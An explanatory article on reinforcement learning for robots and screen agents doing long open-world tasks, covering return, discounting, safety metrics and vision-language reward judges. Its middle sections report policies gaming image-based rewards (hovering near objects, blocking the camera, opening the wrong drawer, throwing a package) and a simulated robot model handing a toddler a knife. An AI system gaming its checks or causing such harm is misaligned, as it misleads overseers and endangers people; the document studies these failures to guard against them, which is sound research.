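# Unsafe behaviour and safety-aware optimisation in reinforcement learning for long, open-world visual tasks

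## Agents that learn from images to carry out long tasks in open worlds

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule returns a number, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Its best-known successes were in board games and video games. Researchers now also apply it to agents that work from camera images or screen pixels and carry out long tasks in places nobody described to them beforehand, such as a game world, a simulated flat, a real kitchen or somebody's web browser. Such an agent can do damage while earning a high score, and if the scoring rule does not count the damage, training does nothing to prevent it. Safety-aware optimisation refers to training methods that take harm into account.

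### A robot fetches a mug

*ShieldVLA* (2026), a paper on training robot models to avoid harm, uses a simulated task in which a robot is told, for example, to find a mug in an unfamiliar house and pick it up. The robot's *observation* consists of images from two cameras, each 384 by 224 pixels, and the text of the instruction. At each step it selects one of 20 *actions*: six move or turn the base, eight move the arm, and the rest work the wrist, pick things up, put them down, or signal that the job or a part of it is over. The *policy* is the function that maps what the robot has observed to its next action; here it is a neural network with a memory of 100 steps. An *episode* is one attempt, from the first image until the robot signals that it has finished or time runs out.

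After each step the robot receives a number called a *reward*. The simplest reward is 1 when the robot picks up the mug and 0 at every other step. A reward that sparse gives an untrained robot almost nothing to learn from, so designers often add *reward shaping*, small intermediate rewards for things like getting closer to the mug. The fetching task in *ShieldVLA* uses both a sparse reward and reward shaping.

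Training aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots + \gamma^T R_T$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximise the average of $G$ over many episodes. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and its exact value matters a lot on long tasks. Suppose the robot earns its one point by reaching the mug at step 500. At the start of the episode, that point is worth less than 0.007 with $\gamma = 0.99$, but about 0.61 with $\gamma = 0.999$. A penalty for breaking something late in the episode, if the reward includes one, shrinks in the same way.

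### Partial views, late rewards and unlisted hazards

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as where the mug is, which doors are open, and whether a child is sitting behind the sofa. A camera image shows only part of it. Robotics researchers therefore usually model their problems as partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent must act on observations that do not fully determine the state (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*). In a first-person shooter, a game seen through an armed character's eyes, an opponent behind a wall is part of the state but does not appear on screen. When a robot handles physical objects, an image can show a mug's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain, and the robot's own arm can block the camera as it reaches (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026,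 *Physical AI*).

Two different states can produce the same image, which matters for safety when only one of them has a person behind the door. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first in text and then controlling a simulated robot. In text, the models were nearly always harmless. When controlling the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and one model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the 30% rate doesn't estimate how often this would happen in real homes. But the contrast between the text and robot results is hard to dismiss, and it means that a model's good behaviour when given a written description of a scene is weak evidence of how it would act there.

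A task is *long-horizon* when hundreds or thousands of steps pass before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Household chores can last minutes, according to *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), and a robot that acts ten times a second makes 1,800 decisions in three minutes. If the job fails, the final reward doesn't show which decision caused the failure. Small risks also add up over that many steps. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step, independent of the other steps, it has only about a one in six chance of completing all 1,800 without one.

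*Open-world* means that nobody has listed the goals, objects and hazards in advance. Researchers often study such settings in Minecraft, a building game with endlessly varied terrain. In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 Minecraft training tasks by randomly sampling terrain, distances, camera views and target objects. Each task gave the agent a picture of the target, outlined and seen from a different viewpoint, and the agent had to find the target and interact with it. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate fourfold when the picture's viewpoint differed strongly from the agent's, and some of the skill carried over to other 3D worlds and to real-world settings without further training. The reward came from an automatic check for changes in the target's blocks. This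 made training on 100,000 tasks practical, but any damage the agent did on the way to the target had no effect on its reward.

Other test beds vary in how open they are. Robot arms at a table work in a fairly closed world, though benchmarks such as LIBERO, with 100 manipulation tasks, vary what the arm must do. The household simulator B1K has more than 1,000 tasks, from tidying rooms to cooking. Computer interfaces are perhaps the most open. Mind2Web, a benchmark listed in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), has about 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites, with a reward for success or failure on each.

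At the end of 2026, a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models can pick metal brackets out of bulk bins and sort them into assembly order on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report on DeepMind's announcement. The company did not disclose the number of trials. General-purpose language models can also control a simulated humanoid, but with uneven results. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. But all the models together put only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no episode ended with laundry in the washing machine.

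### Imitation first, then reinforcement

A robot learning to pick up a mug will almost never succeed through random actions, so it will almost never receive a reward. Developers therefore usually begin with imitation, collecting demonstrations and training the network to predict the demonstrator's action from each observation. Most vision-language-action models (VLAs), large models that take in images and an instruction and output robot or interface actions, learn this way, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). But a small error can take the robot into a situation that no demonstration covers, and Cai and colleagues describe how its performance can then drop sharply. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve the partly working policy, letting the agent make its own mistakes and using the reward to correct them.

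Two algorithms do most of this second stage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Cai and colleagues used in Minecraft, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each situation. The difference between how an action turned out and what the critic predicted is the action's *advantage*, $\hat{A}_t$. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, but only in small moves. It maximises

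$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good action earns no further credit once it has become 20% more likely than before the update. Without the clipping, one lucky episode could pull the policy a long way off course.

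Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic, which by the estimate of Wu and colleagues roughly halves memory and computation. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the robot tries to pick up the mug eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for each success. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the robot learns nothing from these attempts. This is probably part of why Wu and colleagues report limited gains from GRPO on long computer tasks with sparse rewards. GRPO in this form also gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. If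 the robot knocked over a lamp on its way to picking up the mug, the update makes knocking over the lamp more likely too.

Both algorithms usually add a penalty for moving far from the policy learned by imitation. This preserves skills and may also preserve some of the demonstrators' care, but only if the demonstrations showed any.

### Unsafe behaviour and how to count it

In this setting, unsafe behaviour is behaviour that damages people, objects, the agent itself or its environment, whether during training or in use. Examples include a robot that pins someone's hand in a drawer and a browser agent that deletes the wrong folder. The definition includes training because agents try actions for the first time when they explore. Gao and colleagues define safety as keeping risks within stated limits "during learning and operation", and they note that a failed attempt on a real robot can break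 an object or leave the robot in a position from which its plan cannot continue. Unlike a simulator, a real kitchen cannot simply be reset, and Tang and colleagues give this as one reason why the most notable successes of reinforcement learning have come in games and simulation.

To handle harm mathematically, researchers assign a *cost* $c_t$ to each step, for example 1 for every collision and 0 otherwise. The *cumulative cost* is everything the agent incurs in one episode:

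$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t$$

Many designers simply subtract damage from the reward. But if picking up a mug earns 10 points and each collision loses 1, a robot that hits nine things and then picks up the mug still ends with a positive score. Measuring harm as a separate cost lets the designer set a limit on it that no amount of reward can offset, which turns training into a constrained optimisation problem. Someone still has to define that cost, however, and it will leave out any hazard they did not think of.

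Cumulative cost describes how much harm an episode did. For comparing whole policies, researchers more often count episodes. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, sets $S_i = 1$ if episode $i$ reached its goal and $V_i = 1$ if it violated the safety condition, and defines four rates over $N$ episodes:

$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i \qquad \mathrm{VR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i V_i$$

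$$\mathrm{SSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i(1 - V_i) \qquad \mathrm{USR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i V_i$$

SR is the ordinary success rate and VR is the violation rate. SSR, the *safe success rate*, is the share of episodes that reached the goal with no violation, and USR is the share that reached it with at least one, so SR = SSR + USR. Suppose the robot picks up the mug in 70 of 100 episodes and breaks or hits something in 30, including 20 of the successful ones. Then SR is 70% and SSR is 50%.

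The violation rate is a poor guide on its own, because a robot that stands still in the hallway has a violation rate of zero. *MANIGUARD* (2026), another manipulation benchmark, labels such episodes "vacuous-safe" and also reports the violation rate among episodes in which the robot engaged with the task. This can reverse a ranking. A policy that engages in 40% of episodes and causes a violation in half of those has an overall violation rate of 20%, which is better than the 30% of a policy that engages every time, but its rate among engaged episodes is worse, at 50%. Safe success rate doesn't reward inaction, since doing nothing scores zero, but it also doesn't reflect severity, since a scuffed skirting board and a scalded child each count as one violation. Cumulative cost can distinguish them if the designer gave them different costs.

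Many evaluations still report only success rate. It is the main measure on B1K, and *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* calls it the predominant one in assistive robotics. Leaving out safety matters because violations do not come mostly from failed attempts, so agents that succeed more often are not necessarily safer. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), which covers both web and embodied agents, found frequent violations in successful episodes, and differences in success between models did not bring matching differences in safety. In the household tasks of *IS-Bench* (2025), prompting agents to reason about safety made them safer but lowered their average success rate by 9.4%. The agents could largely follow exact safety conditions when the prompt listed them, but they lacked the ability to notice risks that nobody had pointed out, which they would need in an open world.

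### No principled way to write the reward

In an August 2025 survey, Wu and colleagues review more than 200 works on reinforcement learning with images. They claim in their conclusion that reward design for long-horizon, open-world tasks "lacks principled guidance", which risks unsafe behaviour and reward hacking, where an agent scores highly on the reward as written without achieving what its designer wanted. The last remedy they list, after model-based planning, self-supervised visual pre-training and adaptive curricula, is safety-aware optimisation, but they do not develop the idea.

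The methods proposed for long tasks mostly address sparse rewards. One discovers subgoals by splitting episodes where the state visibly changes, such as when a door opens or a mug leaves the shelf, and rewards each stage. Another trains a vision-language model as a critic that scores how much closer each action brings the agent to the goal. A third is hierarchical, with a language model planning the subtasks and a lower-level policy carrying them out. These methods would help a robot reach the mug, but none of them measures what the robot breaks on the way, and the learned critic's scores can also be wrong.

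## Where the reward comes from and how agents exploit its errors

A reward function's input largely determines what kind of mistakes it makes. In a simulator, the reward function can read exactly where a mug is and whether the gripper is holding it. A real robot has only its cameras and joint sensors, so the reward function must infer from images whether the mug has left the shelf. Agents exploit errors in both kinds of reward, but they can also exploit an image-based reward by changing how the scene looks without doing the task.

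### Programmed checks and milestones

The simplest source of reward is a programmed success check, such as the 1 or 0 for picking up the mug. For a state $s$ and a goal $g$, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$R(s,g) = \mathbb{1}(s \text{ accomplishes } g)$$

Recent Minecraft training relies on checks like this. Cai and colleagues used their check for changed blocks as the only reward. Training with it raised average success from 7% to 28% and archery success from under 1% to 28%.

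Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *GROW*, trained a vision-language model, a model that takes in images and text, to play Minecraft from screen pixels. Their check reads the game's own records to see whether the right item has entered the inventory or the right creature has died. An attempt of $H$ steps earns $R = 1$ if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and GROW then spreads this result backwards over the steps:

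$$r_t = \gamma^{H-t} R$$

Unlike plain GRPO, this gives more credit to steps near the end. With $\gamma = 0.995$, an action 128 steps before the finish gets a credit of about 0.53. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it would get about a millionth, and success on crafting and smelting tasks was 34.9% at that setting, compared with 68.4% at $\gamma = 0.995$. Training on only eight tasks also raised success on crafting and smelting tasks the agent had never practised, from 21.3% to 68.2%.

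An agent can't fool a check on the game's records by making the screen look right. The check mainly fails by ignoring damage the agent does along the way. Outside a simulator there are no such records, so engineers use substitutes such as tracking coloured pixels in part of the camera image, which might accept anything of the right colour. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) calls this pixel tracking fragile.

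On long tasks, designers often add rewards for milestones to make the reward less sparse. The best-known schedule comes from the Minecraft diamond task, which research competitions used from 2019. The reward was again computed from the agent's inventory. The agent earned 1 point for its first log, and the points rose through planks, a wooden pickaxe and iron ore to 1,024 for a diamond. Each item earned points only once. Otherwise, an agent could have matched the reward for a diamond by collecting 1,024 logs, which are much easier to find.

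Giving the reward for a milestone only once prevents that kind of farming, but the reward for an early milestone can still keep an agent from reaching a later one. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) consistently found that, in a simulated basketball task, rewards for catching the ball discouraged a humanoid from trying to throw it at the basket. The humanoid failed at the task but caused no harm.

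### Reward code written by a language model

A designer can ask a language model to write checks and milestones instead of writing them by hand. Eureka, a 2023 system, introduced this approach for simulated robots. It takes a description of the task and produces a program that reads the simulator's state and returns a reward at each step. According to Lee and colleagues, Eureka uses the language model to propose several reward programs, trains an agent on each, keeps the best program and revises it using statistics on each part of the reward. On standard walking and manipulation tasks, these rewards matched or beat those written by experts.

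Eureka revises its reward programs using only numerical feedback, without observing the agent's behaviour. Lee and colleagues instructed a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Under rewards from Eureka and from human designers, the humanoid kicked or threw the package instead. The benchmark counted this as a success because the package reached the target. This behaviour comes closer to harm than any other in these experiments, since throwing a real parcel could break its contents or hit someone. However, it happened in simulation, and the researchers measured only success and how well the behaviour matched the instruction.

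The Reward Design Agent adds a visual check. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate reward programs. The system trains a policy on each program and shows GPT-5 videos of the results. GPT-5 scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. The system then rewrites the best program to fix what went wrong, and the process repeats for five rounds.

In one round the humanoid moved the package by leaning its torso on it. GPT-5 noted the weak hand contact and rewrote the code so that the reward for moving the box forward was multiplied by

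$$b = \min(c_{\text{left}}, c_{\text{right}})$$

where each $c$ measures one hand's contact with the box. If either hand lets go, the box's progress earns nothing. Early in this process the policy already had a success rate of 100% but an alignment score of only 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects how closely the behaviour follows the instruction. Alignment later reached 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

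Across four humanoid tasks, the new system averaged 0.70 on alignment, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, but scored lower on success, at 0.42 compared with 0.52. The alignment scores also come from a vision-language model, GPT-4.1, which could make some of the same mistakes as GPT-5. Still, using a judge to choose among eight reward programs leaves less opportunity to exploit its mistakes than training a policy directly on its scores for thousands of episodes.

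### Similarity between video and text

Reward code needs access to the simulator's state. MineCLIP, a Minecraft reward model from 2022, did without it. A reward model is a learned network that scores images, video or trajectories in place of a programmed reward. MineCLIP takes a short clip of gameplay $v$ and a sentence $g$ describing the goal. One network turns the clip into a list of numbers $\phi(v)$, another turns the sentence into a list $\psi(g)$, and the reward depends on how closely the two point in the same direction:

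$$\mathrm{sim}(v,g) = \frac{\phi(v)\cdot\psi(g)}{\lVert\phi(v)\rVert\,\lVert\psi(g)\rVert}$$

The developers trained both networks on narrated Minecraft videos from YouTube, so that a clip of someone shearing a sheep would score highly when paired with a sentence about shearing sheep. The agent then gets feedback throughout an episode, even if it never finishes the task.

However, similarity is a coarse measure. Lee and colleagues point out that quite different failures can get the same score, so the agent learns little about what to fix. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) adds that these models handle negation badly, which directly causes them to reward failed behaviour. This matters for safety because people often express safety conditions as negations. If the instruction is to pick up the mug without touching the glass, a video of the robot touching both may still match it very well.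 The same paper found that rewarding failures reduced the agent's final score more than failing to reward successes did.

### Judges that reward failures

Newer systems usually ask a vision-language model directly whether the task is done. The judge takes the images so far, $o_{1:t}$, and the instruction $\ell$, and returns an estimated reward:

$$\hat r_t = m(o_{1:t}, \ell)$$

Depending on the system, the answer is yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, or a percentage of progress. These judges still make mistakes that a person would easily catch. *RoboReward* (2026), which examines vision-language models as judges of robot behaviour, reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it. The same model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

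Even a small rate of such errors can dominate early training. Suppose a success detector wrongly approves 2% of failed episodes and never misses a success, and an untrained agent succeeds in 1% of episodes. Out of 10,000 episodes, 100 succeed and earn the reward. Of the 9,900 failures, 198 earn it too. So 198 of the 298 rewarded episodes, about 66%, are false successes. In general, for a success rate $p$ and a false-positive rate $f$, the false share is

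$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p)+p}$$

The training algorithm makes the actions in both kinds of rewarded episode more likely. If the agent reaches a 50% success rate, the false share drops to about 2%. But it may never get there, because hovering in front of the mug may be easier to repeat than grasping it. If hovering earns the reward, the agent may learn to hover. It then produces more of the failures that the detector mistakes for successes, so $f$ rises too.

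Gumbsch and colleagues measured much higher error rates in practice. They cut clips from demonstrations of a robot moving a can and used a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to classify whether each clip showed a completed task. It misclassified 26.1% of the unfinished ones as complete. At that rate, the formula gives a false share of 96%, though this isn't a forecast, because an untrained agent's failures look different from half-finished demonstrations. When they trained a policy with rewards from such a detector in a nut-assembly task, the reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. They recorded no harm.

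Their remedy was to change the question. A second model rewrote the instruction up to 100 times, and they kept the version with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{TNR} + 0.01\,\mathrm{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the detector correctly rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. The tiny weight on TPR makes avoiding false successes the priority. On the can task, false positives fell from 26.1% to zero, but the detector now missed 31.2% of real successes. The zero is probably optimistic, because they measured it on the same three demonstrations that they had used to choose the instruction. Even so, policies improved across the simulated tasks, and on a real robot putting a lid on a pot, the new instruction worked about as well as a hand-made success check. Oddly, some of the best instructions described the scene incorrectly. One called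 a blue stick red, apparently because that matched how the model interpreted the image.

### Success and failure can rise together

A reward model can have a low average false-positive rate and still reward one kind of failure almost every time. In one such case, described in *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from a model called Robometer. Robometer takes eight video frames and an instruction and returns a probability of success. They used the simulator's state to track what the arm actually did.

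Before training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of episodes and failed by opening the upper drawer in 14.1%. Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's success check raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, produced the same pattern as Robometer.

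The problem also occurred on a real robot arm. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the original policy, 10.0% with the policies trained on the success check, and 24.2% with those trained on Robometer. These were task failures, and Luo and colleagues did not measure damage, but the same mistake with a medicine cabinet could be more serious.

The usual checks would not have revealed this. The success rate was rising, and Robometer seemed accurate: given a random success and a random failure from the original policy, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. But most failures were easy to recognise because the arm had made little progress. For failures where the arm had opened the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

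A short piece of mathematics explains why both outcomes grew. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy $\pi_0$, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. The best policy then produces each episode $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

With a strong penalty, a type of episode becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all the episodes it competes with. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. Wrong-drawer failures could therefore become more common even though they scored slightly below successes, because they scored above the many attempts in which the arm did almost nothing.

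If every episode gets the average score for its type (about 0.18 for the remaining failures) and $\beta = 0.5$, a value chosen for illustration, then by the formula success would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The measured rates after training were about 27% for success and 25% for wrong-drawer failures.

Luo and colleagues turned this into a test that a designer can run before training. The designer records between 120 and 512 episodes from the starting policy, labels the wrong-object failures, and checks whether those failures score higher than the episodes they could replace. The test was correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. It requires far fewer episodes than a training run, which uses 5,040. But the designer has to know which kind of failure to label, which is harder in an open world than with a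 cabinet of three drawers.

### SOLE-R1, a judge that reasons about video

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, tried to build a judge that policies would find harder to fool. At each step, their model receives the instruction, the first frame of the video, the most recent frames and its own previous estimate. It writes a short explanation of what has changed and what remains to be done, then gives a progress score $p_t$ between −100 and 100. The reward is

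$$r_t = \psi\,\mathrm{clip}(p_t, -c, c)$$

where $\psi$ scales the score and $c$ caps it. If the robot's gripper moves towards a can, the score should rise, and if the can slips out of its grip, the score should fall.

To teach the model what failure looks like, the researchers inserted random actions into expert demonstrations in a simulator, where they could calculate progress from the true distances between gripper, object and goal. They also played some segments of real videos backwards, so that an object near its goal moved away from it. This gave them 1.2 million examples of reasoning from 41,000 videos. The model first learned to imitate the written explanations, then was trained with reinforcement learning to give accurate progress scores.

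Robots then tried to learn 40 tasks, in four simulation suites and on a real table. They started from random actions and learned only from the judge's scores, without demonstrations or access to the true reward. They reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 as the judge, 7 with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini. Specialised reward models that don't write out their reasoning, including Robometer and RoboReward, led to almost no success outside one of the simulation suites.

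To find out how often policies were fooling the judges, Schroeder and colleagues compared the progress each judge reported with the true result. When robots trained on GPT-5 or Gemini failed, the judge usually reported high progress while true success stayed near zero. When robots trained on SOLE-R1 failed, its scores were usually low as well. It recognised the failure, but its scores were too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from. The researchers also reviewed 100 episodes by hand and assigned each failure to its main cause:

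| Main error in reviewed failures | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reported success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not tell the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on things looking nearly right | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

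These percentages are shares of a small sample of reviewed failures, so they don't measure how often each judge will wrongly reward a policy. But they suggest that SOLE-R1 errs in the safer direction, missing progress more often than it reports false success.

The reward model seems to be harder to exploit largely because its training data includes varied failures. Policies exploited it much more when it was trained only on expert videos and simple reversals, without the random-action failures. Robots hovered near objects, lined themselves up as if about to finish, or blocked the camera's view of what had gone wrong. Removing the written reasoning instead mostly made the reward flatter and noisier.

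The formula can also be exploited to some extent. It gives reward for the level of progress at every step, so before discounting and the cap, a robot that stays at a score of 60 for 100 steps collects as much reward as one that stays at 100 for 60 steps. Schroeder and colleagues found that SOLE-R1 sometimes gave moderate scores when the gripper was only near a handle, and that this could draw robots towards unproductive positions.

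They warn that policies "can still exploit reward errors under distribution shift" (in situations unlike the training data), and that physical robots therefore need external constraints, monitoring and validation. In their experiments, reward exploitation left tasks undone, and they measured progress and success but not damage.

### Why images are easy to exploit

Like the agent, a judge that works from images sees only part of the state and has to guess the rest. Schroeder and colleagues found that the general-purpose models judged an object to be lifted when it was hidden behind the gripper, and judged the gripper to be holding an object when it was only close to it. A policy can learn to create views that cause these errors. The robot in the mug task could be rewarded for moving its hand between the camera and the mug, and would then have no reason to learn to grasp.

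The camera's position also matters, because a gripper in front of a mug and a gripper around it can look almost the same from one angle. An object's position in the image can affect the score too. When Luo and colleagues had a robot stack one of two cubes, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one starting position, whichever cube the robot used. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% of episodes when a similar-looking wrong cube started in that position, and reduced them to zero when the right cube started there.

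Some physical changes are barely visible. Turning on a switch can change hardly any pixels, and a camera may miss the brief moment when a latch opens. The judge can also detect an action but fail to match it to the right object. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to episodes in which the robot had opened the middle one.

Reinforcement learning makes this worse by taking the robot into situations that the judge's training videos never covered. Expert demonstrations rarely include an arm twisted in front of the lens or a can balanced on its edge, but a policy that starts with random actions will get into many such situations. If one of them gets a high score, training makes it more common. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of videos is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on the videos the policy will eventually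 produce.

### Will better reward models solve the problem?

If judges' mistakes cause the exploitation, more accurate judges should reduce it, and the evidence partly supports this. Robots learned more than three times as many tasks with rewards from SOLE-R1 as with rewards from GPT-5, with much less exploitation. In the lid-and-pot task, a better instruction alone brought an existing model close to a hand-made reward. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro both date from 2025, and current models may well be better judges.

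But improvements so far have not removed the problem. Robometer criticised RoboReward for giving high scores to robots that acted on the wrong object, and Luo and colleagues then found the same weakness in Robometer. Making a judge stricter also makes it miss more real successes, so the reward becomes sparser. SOLE-R1's failures were mostly of that kind, and 16 of its 40 tasks stayed below 50% success.

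The most complete fix in these experiments kept the same reward model, Robometer, and changed the images it scored. After each simulated episode, Luo and colleagues moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to where it had started, then rendered the images again. An arm that had opened the wrong drawer now appeared to have done nothing. Wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points during training, compared with 10.9 with the original images, and success rose slightly more. On the real arm, the resulting policies made the mistake in 10.8% of trials, down from 24.2%. The method needs a simulator during training, and it works because the researchers knew which kind of mistake to remove. Limiting how far training could move the policy from its starting point only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures.

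Long tasks will probably be harder than the short manipulation tasks used in most of these experiments, because a judge's rare mistakes add up over a long episode, just as an agent's do. Some training methods, including the one published with Robometer, stop an episode as soon as the judge classifies it as a success, so a single mistake can end the task and reward the robot for a failure. On drawer episodes in *CriticHack*, the Robometer method's stopping test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of real successes.

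Better reward models are useful, but evaluators still need to check a policy's behaviour against something other than the reward it trained on, such as the true state in simulation or a person's review of sampled videos from a real robot. Even a reward model that always detected correctly whether the right drawer was open would give full reward to a robot that broke the handle while opening it, unless the instruction mentioned the handle.

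## How a correct task reward leads to harm it does not mention

Suppose the reward for picking up the mug is perfectly accurate, so a robot can't earn it by hiding its gripper or picking up the wrong object. A robot trained on this reward can still break a glass, scorch a worktop or knock someone over, because none of those events changes the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that in 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed side effects and unsafe exploration as concrete problems in AI safety, separate from reward hacking.

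### Damage that leaves the reward unchanged

If the robot's elbow knocks a glass off the counter on the way to the mug, the return is the same as for a clean reach, so training gives the robot no reason to avoid the glass. Going round it usually takes a few extra steps, and if those steps lower the return at all, training steers the robot towards the careless reach.

An agent can do this kind of damage even when its task requires no changes to the world. In Weights & Biases' *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments*, agents moved through a grid filled with patterns from Conway's Game of Life, and the benchmark measured how many patterns they disrupted. Some agents had to build things, some had to remove things, and some only had to find the exit. The agents looking for the exit disrupted the most, perhaps because they covered more ground. The ranking is tentative because it comes from one run per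 task.

A simulator can hide such damage by letting agents collide with objects without consequence. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six published agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. Under the simulator's usual setting, an agent that walks into a sofa slides along it. Between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful episodes included contact of this kind, though the contact could be as light as a scrape along a wall. When obstacles stopped the agent instead, success fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, so many of the successes had depended on sliding. The study compared finished agents, not training methods, so it does not show what caused the contact.

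Robot arms have the same problem. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks existing policies against limits such as 200 newtons of contact force, 15 degrees of tilt for a carried object and 5 millimetres of movement for an object that isn't part of the task. Fifteen tabletop policies succeeded in more than 90% of episodes, yet each broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of them. In kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful episodes broke a limit. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than the older OpenVLA-7B but stayed within the limits in fewer episodes (72.0% compared with 77.4%). Some of these violations are minor, since moving a salt shaker by 6 millimetres counts as one.

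Researchers have tried to penalise side effects without listing each one. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two such ideas, a penalty for making states unreachable and a learned estimate of which actions an agent cannot reverse.

### Why discounting favours the risky shortcut

Discounting adds time pressure, which can turn indifference into a preference for the dangerous option. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. The short one takes 100 steps and carries a 5% chance of harm at the first step, say from squeezing past a child. The safe one takes 150 steps. The goal pays 1 either way, and the harm doesn't stop the robot from reaching it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the goal is worth

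$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.366 \quad\text{by the short route,}\qquad 0.99^{150} \approx 0.221 \quad\text{by the safe one.}$$

A policy that maximises return takes the short route. If the designer subtracts a penalty $K$ whenever harm occurs, the two routes are equally good when

$$\gamma^{100} - 0.05K = \gamma^{150}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad K = \frac{\gamma^{100}-\gamma^{150}}{0.05}.$$

This gives a break-even penalty of about 2.9, so the designer has to count hurting the child as almost three times as important as reaching the goal before the robot goes round. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the break-even penalty is only about 0.88, even though the child is in as much danger as before, because 50 extra steps now reduce the discounted reward by less.

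*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes discounting by a constant factor as equivalent to assuming a known, constant risk at every step that the agent won't survive to collect its reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the assumed risk is 1% per step, or about 39% over the 50 extra steps of the safe route. A 5% chance of harm is small by comparison. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the assumed risk over those 50 steps is just under 5%.

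A task reward can discourage accidents that stop the robot, such as falling down the stairs. If an accident on the short route ended the episode, then with $\gamma = 0.999$ the short route would be worth $0.95 \times 0.905 \approx 0.8596$ and the safe one 0.8606, so the robot would narrowly prefer the safe route even without a penalty for accidents. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it would still prefer the short route, by 0.348 to 0.221. The task reward gives no protection to a bystander whose injury doesn't slow the robot down.

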